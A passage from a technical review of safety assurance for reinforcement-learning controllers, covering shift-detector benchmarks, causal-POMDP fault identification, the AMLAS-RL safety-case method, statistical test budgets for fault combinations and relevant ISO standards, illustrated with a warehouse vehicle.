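| Random noise in readings | $O$ | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Readings drop to zero | $O$ | Time-series features | 0.998 |
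| Readings shuffled over time | $O$ | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Readings jump and vary more | $O$ | State density | 0.997 |
| Readings arrive late | $O$ | Dynamics | 0.697 |
| Engine repeats an earlier command | $X$ | State density | 0.919 |
| All movements scaled up | $P$ | Dynamics | 0.927 |
| Movements scaled only when the main engine fires | $P$ | Dynamics | 0.636 |
| Scaling grows over 200 steps | $P$ | Dynamics | 0.869 |

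The dynamics detector did best in all three comparisons for $P$. But for the stuck engine, a detector that only measures how common each state is did best, probably because repeated thrust sends the lander to places it never normally visits. A fault in one component can thus be easiest to detect through its effects on another part of the loop. The table also overstates how well a developer can expect to do, because the best detector in each comparison is known only after the test, and a developer has to choose one beforehand.

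Late readings are hard to detect because each one is a normal reading from a moment earlier. This is worrying for a vehicle, which can hit someone because its camera lags. The five sensor tests altered the recordings after the flight, so the policy never acted on the false readings. The tests therefore measure how visible the fault is in a log. If the fault occurred during flight, the policy's reactions could make the fault easier or harder to detect.

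A later, broader study by the same team, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), compares 15 detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. Their new detector, ACTI, fits one model that predicts the next state from the current state and command, and another that works backwards from the next state. It takes the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods, measures how unusual that difference is for the time step, and averages the result over 20 steps.

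ACTI had an average AUROC of 0.958, against 0.917 for PEDM. Without its backward model, ACTI had a similar AUROC and raised alarms sooner, and Mittag and colleagues recommend this forward-only version. In one set of tests, averaging over 20 steps instead of using a single step added 0.040 to the AUROC. Including the command added only 0.010 overall. Mittag and colleagues also ran all 15 detectors on clean episodes with a made-up starting time for a change. Eight appeared to detect a change under the older before-and-after comparison.

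The average AUROC of 0.958 covers only four changes, because Mittag and colleagues kept those whose severity they could control in every environment. Three are corrupted observations and one is a stuck actuator. None directly changes $P$, as the heavy box does, so a developer worried about payloads can't rely on this average. Despite the high AUROC, a threshold that flags 95% of the scores after a change also flags 12.8% of the matching clean scores. A vehicle that computes ten scores a second would exceed that threshold more than once a second, on average, in normal driving. For alarms, Mittag and colleagues use a stricter threshold, the 95th percentile of clean scores.

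None of these newer benchmarks counts the crashes that a fallback prevents. They measure more carefully than before whether a detector can notice a change, but they go no further than the arm study in assessing whether the change is dangerous.

The logs can lack the information needed to find the source of a change. In the stuck-actuator tests, the detector receives the command the policy issued, not the action the actuator carried out. It can register the resulting movement as unusual, but it may not be able to distinguish a stuck actuator from a change in the dynamics using the log alone. An encoder on each wheel would provide some of the missing information.

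### Finding the component that changed

Methods for describing which part of a process has changed predate these benchmarks. AdaRL, published in 2021 by Huang, Feng and colleagues, uses several training environments to learn a small set of numbers that describe how their observations, transitions and rewards differ. It estimates those numbers for a new environment from a few samples and gives them to the policy, which can then adapt without further training. Its experiments changed different parts of cart-pole and Atari games. AdaRL was designed for adaptation and depends on training environments that already vary in relevant ways.

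In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) make the unknown change part of what the controller has to infer. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an MDP in which the controller receives incomplete observations and keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state. In the causal version, the state consists of separate variables, such as position, friction and the position reading, each with a rule that depends only on the variables that directly influence it. A shift $\sigma$ replaces one or more of these rules. For example, a sensor fault changes the rule for a sensor reading.

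The belief then covers pairs of a state and a shift. After the command $a$ and the new observation $o'$, the updated belief is

$$b'(s',\sigma) = \frac{O(o' \mid s')}{\Pr(o' \mid a,b)} \sum_s b(s,\sigma) \prod_i T_i\big(v'_i \mid a, \mathrm{pa}(V'_i); \sigma\big),$$

where $v'_i$ is the new value of variable $i$, $\mathrm{pa}(V'_i)$ stands for the values of the variables that influence it, and $T_i$ is its rule under shift $\sigma$. The sum predicts how likely the new state is under each shift, $O$ removes states that contradict the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

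Suppose the vehicle receives a command to move one cell, and the position sensor reports no movement. Before the command, the belief assigns 90% to "nothing has changed", 5% to a slippery floor and 5% to a frozen position sensor. Under these explanations, the chances of this report are 1%, 50% and 100% respectively. Multiplying these chances by the earlier probabilities and rescaling gives about 11%, 30% and 60%, so a frozen sensor is now the most likely explanation. If the sensor reports movement after the next command, the probability of a frozen sensor drops to zero and a slippery floor becomes the most likely, at about 58%.

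The method requires the developer to supply the causal structure, the normal rules, a set of possible shifts and a prior probability for each. A fault outside the set can't receive any probability, so its effects count as evidence for whichever listed fault resembles it. If a dirty lens and weak brakes can occur together, that combination needs its own entry in the set. If two listed faults produce the same reports, data can't change the ratio of their probabilities.

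The update also keeps $\sigma$ fixed from step to step, which suits a fault that is present from the start. If a brake fails halfway through a long run, the many normal steps before the failure will have made "nothing has changed" almost certain, and the belief may need many abnormal steps to recover. A developer could add a separate shift for each possible starting time, but this multiplies the number of hypotheses.

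Ceriscioli and Mohan illustrate the limits of identification with a fair coin that, after some alteration, comes up heads three quarters of the time. The alteration might turn half of all tails into heads, or it might turn all tails into heads and half of all heads into tails. Both produce the same data, but the difference matters as soon as something else changes. If the original coin had come up heads 90% of the time, the first alteration would give 95% heads and the second 55%.

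The paper's main theorem is that, over a finite number of steps, the best expected return is still the maximum of a set of linear functions of the belief, as in an ordinary POMDP, so existing planning methods apply. The paper contains no experiments. A developer with a frozen policy could use the belief update alone as a monitor, but would need to test how well it works when the rules or priors are wrong.

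Wibowo and colleagues describe finding the source from data as an "inverse problem" and leave it to future research. Some cases, like the mirrored camera, have no solution without an independent measurement.

The detector benchmarks could easily be extended to measure this task. An experimenter would make each change in turn, have the monitor identify the component that changed, and tabulate the answers against the true sources. The test should include pairs of changes, as well as faults missing from the monitor's list, for which the correct answer is "don't know". Mistaking a motor fault for a slippery floor may do little harm if both lead the vehicle to slow down, but mistaking weak brakes for a dirty lens is worse if the response is to brake hard.

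## Safety arguments built on the decomposition

To form a safety case, hazard tables, bounds, test results and monitors must be organized into an argument that supports a claim. In 2025, Imrie and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS-RL, a method for doing this for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. It adapts an existing six-stage method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). AMLAS-RL divides the argument by stage of development instead of by MDP component, so a developer still has to work out where in the argument the threats to each component belong.

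### Six stages and one delivery vehicle

The example is a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal, avoid one obstacle and spend little time in several unsafe zones. Its network receives 48 range readings, 16 each for the goal, the zones and the obstacle, and sets the speed of each wheel. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step.

Stage 1 sets the scope and the safety requirements. Here the team carries out a HAZOP study, a structured search for hazards, and concludes that about 20 time steps in unsafe zones could endanger the goods. The three requirements are:

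- **SR1:** the vehicle reaches the goal with energy left with a probability of at least 0.6.
- **SR2:** it spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
- **SR3:** it hits the obstacle with a probability of at most 0.1.

Stage 2 translates these into requirements for the learned part. For an object detector, this could be an acceptable rate of missed objects. The controller in the example drives the whole vehicle, so the requirements carry over unchanged.

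Stage 3 differs most from the original AMLAS. Its outputs for supervised learning are datasets, but a reinforcement learner generates its own data by acting, so the outputs become a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers have no access to it. The original criteria for datasets are applied to the simulator and the training instead. The simulator must reproduce the real dynamics, cover the operating environment and supply inputs like those of the deployed system, and the learner must explore widely enough during training.

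In Stage 4 the developers choose a reward and train the controller. This vehicle earns reward for approaching the goal, and loses 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. In the internal test of 1,000 random trials, it reached the goal in 60.2% of trials and hit the obstacle in 7.56%, though the second figure cannot be exact because 7.56% of 1,000 is not a whole number. In Stage 5 the independent team verifies the controller, and in Stage 6 the controller is put into the complete system and its errors are logged. At the end of each stage, the team fills in a template of claims with that stage's evidence, and the completed templates form the safety argument.

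The verification team ran 500 trials with random positions and 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also used 5,000 trials to estimate a Markov chain, a simplified model of the vehicle's progress, which it analysed with a model checker.

| | Random trials | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal with energy left | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
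| Average time steps in unsafe zones | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle generally complies but fails SR1 and SR2 when it starts near the obstacle, and they advise returning to Stage 3.

### What the verification results support

The evidence for SR1 is weaker than it appears in the table. With 304 successes in 500 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 56% to 65%, which includes rates below the required 60%. If the true rate is 60.8%, a team would need about 10,000 trials before the lower confidence limit reached 60%. The failure near the obstacle is also uncertain, because a vehicle with a true success rate of exactly 60% would do this badly in roughly a quarter of such tests.

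SR2 limits the time in unsafe zones on each mission, but the team checked only the average. An average of 15.5 steps could come from 90% of missions spending 5 steps in unsafe zones and 10% spending 110. The team needed to report the share of missions above 20 steps, which they could have calculated from the same trials.

The evidence for SR3 is better. With 27 collisions in 500 trials, the upper 95% limit on the collision probability is about 7%, which is below 10%. For trials that start near the obstacle, the limit is about 11%, so they don't establish SR3 either.

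The model check may amount to 5,000 more random trials rather than independent confirmation. If the transition probabilities are frequencies counted from complete trials, and the chain starts in the same proportions as those trials, its probability of reaching the goal equals the share of trials that reached it. This holds even if the simplified states leave out something important, so the close agreement with the random trials does not validate the model. The published formulas also swap the labels for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so taken literally they require a collision in at least 60% of runs. The reported results show what the team meant, but a reviewer should catch such an error before the formula enters a safety case.

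Starting near the obstacle in effect changes the starting distribution $\mu_0$, the only component that changes in the example. Imrie and colleagues assume that the simulator captures the vehicle and its environment perfectly, so their argument does not cover a dirty sensor, a weak motor or a slippery floor. They plan a larger demonstration with a physical robot, which will need separate evidence about the gap between simulator and reality.

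The method has room for these threats at every stage:

| Stage | Main output | Where threats to components would enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements | A hazard table that gives the component for each hazard |
| 2. Requirements | Requirements for the controller | The permitted size of each change, such as the minimum detection range |
| 3. Data | Training and test plans | The components and combinations that the simulator varies |
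| 4. Learning | Trained controller | The changes and overrides present during training |
| 5. Verification | Independent results | Tests of each change and of combinations |
| 6. Deployment | Integration results and error log | Real sensors and motors, monitors and fallback policies |

A threat can still be identified at one stage and left out of a later one. Suppose Stage 1 lists a lagging camera, but nobody adds a lag to the Stage 3 simulator. The Stage 5 results can then be excellent but provide no evidence about lag. Tracing each threat through all six rows would expose the omission.

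### An argument from an OOD detector

In their 2024 study, Haider and colleagues propose a process for the part of the argument that relies on a monitor. It has five steps:

1. Define the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is supposed to work.
2. Work out how unknown events could show themselves in this task and environment.
3. Design a detector for events of that kind.
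4. Choose the alarm threshold.
5. Choose a fallback policy.

They add a confidence argument, an idea from a 2011 paper by Hawkins and colleagues. The safety argument gives reasons why the system is safe, and the confidence argument gives reasons to trust the safety argument. Confidence can fail in the context, the evidence or the inference.

Confidence in the context depends on steps 1 and 2. If the engineers expect unknown events to appear as strange positions, they may install a state monitor and miss a change in weight. The list of MDP components helps because they can go through it and ask how a change to each one would appear in the data.

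The evidence comes from the detector and from tests of it. In the robot-arm experiments, high scores for noticing a change often went with late alarms, so a safety case that relied on those scores would have missed the delay. Events that nobody anticipated are even harder to test for. Haider and colleagues concede that their five altered environments stopped being truly unknown once they had defined them. A developer who tests a detector on invented surprises still has to argue that real ones will resemble them.

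Whether a working alarm reduces injuries depends on the threshold and the fallback policy. Even a perfect alarm would not have saved most of the boxes that moved by themselves. A warehouse vehicle that brakes when an alarm goes off may be safe in an open aisle but dangerous on a ramp.

Haider and colleagues also describe a 2019 architecture by Biondi and colleagues, in which a monitor chooses between a learned model and a safe fallback. Its designers claim that only the fallback then needs certification, but they left the design of the monitor for later. The safety argument therefore depends on the monitor, because the uncertified model keeps driving whenever the monitor misses a dangerous change.

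### A worked argument for the warehouse vehicle

The following argument is an illustration with invented limits. No one has built or assessed this safety case.

The top claim is that, in one named warehouse, a specified frozen policy touches a person in at most 0.2% of 200-step runs. This is a weak target, since at 200 runs a day it would allow a contact every two and a half days on average, but it is still hard to support.

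The state contains the positions and speeds of the vehicle and the people, the shelf layout and the load. It doesn't contain the floor's grip, so a wet floor changes $P$. "Action" means the command. One sub-claim says that the failure probability is at most 0.001 when nothing has changed, and 3,000 runs without a contact support it. Five more say that it is at most 0.001 when a single component has changed within these limits:

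| Component | Permitted change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Starting distribution | Any marked bay, any heading, up to 500 kg of load | 3,000 runs with starts and loads taken from dispatch records |
| Observation mechanism | Detection range of at least 2.5 m | 3,000 runs with a dusty lens, and a range check every morning |
| Action execution | Braking starts within 0.4 s and reaches at least 0.6 m/s² | 3,000 runs with delayed, weakened brakes, and a brake test every morning |
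| Transitions | At least half the usual grip, and people who don't step aside | 3,000 runs on a treated floor with moving dummies |
| Rewards | Any new delivery bonuses or penalties | Inspection of the network's inputs, to show that it receives no reward signal |

These sub-claims do not yet imply the top claim, which needs four linking claims:

1. *Assignment.* Every identified hazard appears under exactly one component. Two analysts assign the hazards separately, using the written definitions of state and action, and resolve any differences.
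2. *Combinations.* The failure probability is also at most 0.001 for every combination of permitted changes.
3. *Residual threats.* At most 1 run in 200 contains a change that exceeds its limit or is missing from the list, and the monitor and fallback policy prevent a contact in at least 80% of those runs.
4. *Model boundary.* The model includes everything that affects whether the vehicle touches a person in this warehouse, and the test runs represent real ones. A site survey, records from similar vehicles and comparisons of simulated with real runs support this.

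If all the claims hold, the failure probability is at most

$$0.001 + 0.005 \times 0.2 = 0.002 .$$

If the monitor prevents no contacts, the bound rises to 0.006, three times the target. The developer can support the figure of 1 run in 200 by inspecting about 600 runs and finding no excessive change, but inspectors find only what they know to look for. The 80% figure is even harder to support, because nobody can draw a random sample of unlisted threats. A cautious developer would assume that the monitor prevents no contacts from unlisted threats and try to make those threats rarer.

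The tests also have to match the timing of the changes. If every tested fault begins before the run and lasts until it ends, brakes that fail halfway through a run remain a residual threat, even when their force stays within the permitted limit.

### The price of covering combinations

If a controller fails in 0.1% of runs, the chance that it completes $n$ independent runs without a failure is $0.999^n$. This drops below 5% at $n = 2{,}995$, so about 3,000 failure-free runs are enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.1%. If one run fails, the same conclusion requires about 4,740 runs in total.

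Five components can change in 31 combinations, of which five involve a single change and 26 involve two or more. Testing all 31 at one level of severity takes about 93,000 runs. If each change can be mild or severe, there are 242 combinations to test, which takes about 726,000 runs. Supporting the top claim used as an example earlier, one contact in 10,000 runs, would take ten times as many runs in either case.

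If each run and reset takes two minutes, 93,000 runs on a real vehicle take 3,100 hours, or more than four months of continuous testing. A fast simulator can finish them much sooner, but the safety argument then also needs evidence that the simulator represents the faults correctly.

Even 93,000 runs don't give 95% confidence in all 31 results together. One safe way to get that confidence is to divide the 5% chance of error equally among the results. Each condition then needs about 6,430 runs, for a total of about 199,000.

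The controller must also be much better than the target to be likely to pass. To have a 90% chance of completing 93,000 runs without a failure, it can fail at most about once in 880,000 runs. Allowing a few failures in a longer test would make the programme less likely to reject a good controller, but would require more runs.

The reward component offers an easy saving. Changing the reward does not affect a frozen policy that doesn't receive it, so inspecting the inputs can replace every test that involves it, as long as the set of unsafe states stays the same. This leaves 15 combinations of four components and 45,000 runs. Further savings need assumptions about interactions:

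| Test plan for four components | Changed conditions | Runs | Assumption about untested combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 15 | 45,000 | None |
| Every single change and every pair | 10 | 30,000 | No failure requires three or more changes |
| Every group of three | 4 | 12,000 | A dangerous change or pair remains dangerous in at least one group of three, and no failure requires all four changes |
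| All four changes together | 1 | 3,000 | Adding a change never makes the vehicle safer |

The plan with groups of three is an example of pairwise testing, in which each pair of components appears in every arrangement: both changed, only one changed and neither changed. The runs with nothing changed supply the last arrangement. The plan needs few tests because each one covers several pairs. For example, the observation mechanism and action execution change together in one group with the transitions and in another with the starting distribution. If an unusual start makes the vehicle slow down and hides the danger of changing this pair, the group with the transitions can still reveal it, but a test of all four changes together would miss it.

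Pairwise testing was designed to find failures, however, whereas a safety case has to bound their probability. If a pair appears in two groups and both groups pass, the bound of 0.001 applies to the pair by itself only under the assumption in the table. The plan of testing single changes and pairs also needs its assumption, because three faults can be dangerous together even when no two of them are, as in the braking example.

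### Replacing tests with physical arguments and bounds

Some combinations can be ruled out by design. The permitted changes to the camera and brakes allow a detection range of 2.5 m, a delay of 0.4 s and a deceleration of 0.6 m/s². At a speed $v$, the vehicle stops in time for a stationary person if

$$0.4\,v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 0.6} \le 2.5 .$$

At 1.5 m/s, the left-hand side is 2.475 m. Because the calculation uses the worst permitted value of each fault, a speed limit of 1.5 m/s covers every permitted combination of these faults. The calculation assumes that the person stands still, the floor has enough grip for the deceleration, the speed limiter works, and something issues the braking command. A learned controller might not issue that command, so the calculation supports the safety case only if a simple, trusted rule triggers the brakes.

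Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) build safety into the policy's actions in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*. Each action the policy can choose is a control law that keeps the system within a set of safe states once it is inside (a forward-invariant set), so a poor choice does not make the system unsafe. In simulations of a quadcopter hovering under disturbance, all the policies they evaluated preserved safety. An argument of this kind could replace many tests of what the policy has learned, but it would still need evidence that the real dynamics and disturbances stay within the limits assumed in the proof, and that the control laws receive a sufficiently accurate state estimate.

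An interlock can also exclude combinations of faults. If a vehicle cannot start after failing its brake test, the developer no longer has to consider weak brakes at the start of a run together with other faults. But the brakes can fail later, and one electrical fault could disable both the brakes and the test. The safety case then needs evidence about how the interlock can fail and which causes could make it fail together with the brakes.

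With uniform bounds, the developer does not have to test combinations of changes, because the limits on each mechanism's change per step add up. Suppose the developer allows the sensors, motors and floor to add 0.001 in total to the failure probability over 200 steps. If each gets an equal share, the limit per mechanism is about 0.0000017 per step. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 1.8 million consecutive trials of each mechanism without a departure from its nominal behaviour. Each time step is one trial, so 9,000 fully instrumented runs would supply enough for all three mechanisms. But the limit must hold in every state, and a million trials on a straight aisle provide little evidence about a wet ramp. A brake that is always slightly weak also exceeds the limit, because it departs from its nominal behaviour at every step.

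Formal verification also needs evidence about its model. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes provably safe reinforcement learning as verification on an abstract model that contains the safety-relevant behaviour of the original MDP. If the real vehicle can skid but the model does not include skidding, the proof may be correct and still not cover it. The paper assumes that a fallback controller is already available.

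Measuring how often a rare combination of changes occurs can take less work than testing it. *Reliability assessment and safety arguments for machine learning* (2022) takes a related approach to classifiers, combining evidence of robustness with an operational profile, which describes how often different inputs occur in use. In the warehouse, the developer could count every run with three or more changes as a failure. If at most 1 in 10,000 runs is of this kind, this adds 0.0001 to the bound. Showing that they are this rare takes about 30,000 inspected runs without one. These can be ordinary deliveries, but someone has to check the lens, brakes, floor and starting position independently each time.

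### Dividing by component, stage or function

Dividing a safety argument by component is a good way to work out what the controller has to withstand, because every change to the one-step model falls under some component and the combinations can be counted. It doesn't reveal mistakes in the development process. If the developers tune the policy on the verification scenarios, the results for all five components are unreliable even though no component has changed.

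AMLAS-RL's division by stage is better at catching such mistakes, because its separate verification plan is meant to prevent that kind of tuning. A team can also list every stage of its own process, which nobody can do for the hazards in a warehouse. But completing every stage doesn't ensure safety. A team can carefully write requirements, train, verify and deploy without ever considering a power dip that weakens the camera and the brakes together.

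A division by function follows the structure of the machine. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) includes a Sense-Plan-Act model. For the warehouse vehicle, one team could be responsible for detecting people, another for choosing a command and a third for braking. Each team can promise the others something measurable, such as a detection range of 2.5 m, and the stopping-distance formula combines these promises. This makes the interaction between camera and brakes easier to find than in a list of separate hazards.

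But a single network that turns camera images into wheel speeds has no separate step that detects a person, so there may be no output on which to test the promise. The floor and the starting position are conditions under which every function has to work, rather than functions of the vehicle.

The three divisions can be used together. AMLAS-RL can supply the overall structure, the component list can fill the Stage 3 and Stage 5 test plans, and the functional diagram can help engineers find shared causes, such as a common power supply. The safety case should still state which division supports the top claim. The same 3,000 runs count as one piece of evidence even if they appear under a component, a stage and a function.

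### Standards

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a function is inadequate. The 2022 edition is still the published one. ISO is preparing a second edition and began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026. The draft covers road vehicles in series production, so it does not apply to a warehouse vehicle, although a developer could borrow its methods.

The scope of ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and faults covered by ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in road vehicles, so changes to the same MDP component can fall inside or outside it. Glare that the camera system cannot handle falls under ISO 21448, a broken camera chip under ISO 26262, and an attacker who alters the images under neither, although all three change the observation mechanism $O$. A developer who divides the argument by component therefore also has to record the cause of each change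 to know which standard applies.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, is more directly about learned components. It covers inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI elements, and describes properties that can support a safety claim. It too applies only to series-production road vehicles. ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026, and two proposed successors have been abandoned.

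The replacement appears to be a series of standards. ISO registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, which covers definitions and concepts, as a project on 7 October 2026. It has also registered Part 2, which will set general requirements and an AI safety lifecycle so that later parts can add detail for particular methods such as machine learning. DIN, the German standards body, lists two related reports of its own, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, both begun on 2 June 2026. All of these projects are still unfinished, including for developers who want to cite them in a safety case.

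### Missing evidence from deployed systems

A limited search found no public safety case for a deployed controller trained by reinforcement learning. The closest examples concern research vehicles and other kinds of machine learning.

Sivakumar (2024), in *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a safety case by hand for a component of the Quanser QCar, a small research car. Imrie and colleagues describe it as a reinforcement-learning component. The work applied AMLAS stages 1, 2 and 6 to an existing system, so it skipped the stages that manage the data, train the model and verify it independently. Those stages would provide most of the evidence about threats to components.

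*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for a machine-learning component in SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system. It is a useful example of connecting evidence to claims about a learned component, but SMIRK does not learn a control policy by trial and error. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber Physical System* (2025) describes safety cases for reinforcement learning as challenging to construct and demonstrates a framework on three applications in small autonomous vehicles.

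Sivakumar says complete safety cases are hard to obtain because publishing one may reveal the system's design to competitors or attackers, and because writing one takes a large team a long time. The SMIRK project took about two years. A safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to about 400 other documents.

None of the hazard analyses, experiments or safety arguments described so far includes data on failures in real service, sorted by MDP component. Without such data, a developer has to guess the three frequencies that the worked argument needs: how often the lens is dusty, how often the brakes are weak at the same time, and how often something happens that is not on the list.

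An operator could start collecting data without waiting for accidents. For a random sample of runs, staff would measure the starting position, detection range, braking force and floor grip independently of the controller, and record them with the commands and the movements that followed. Staff should record near misses separately, because if only one run in 1,000 ends in contact, even an operator with a large fleet would take a long time to learn much from contacts alone.
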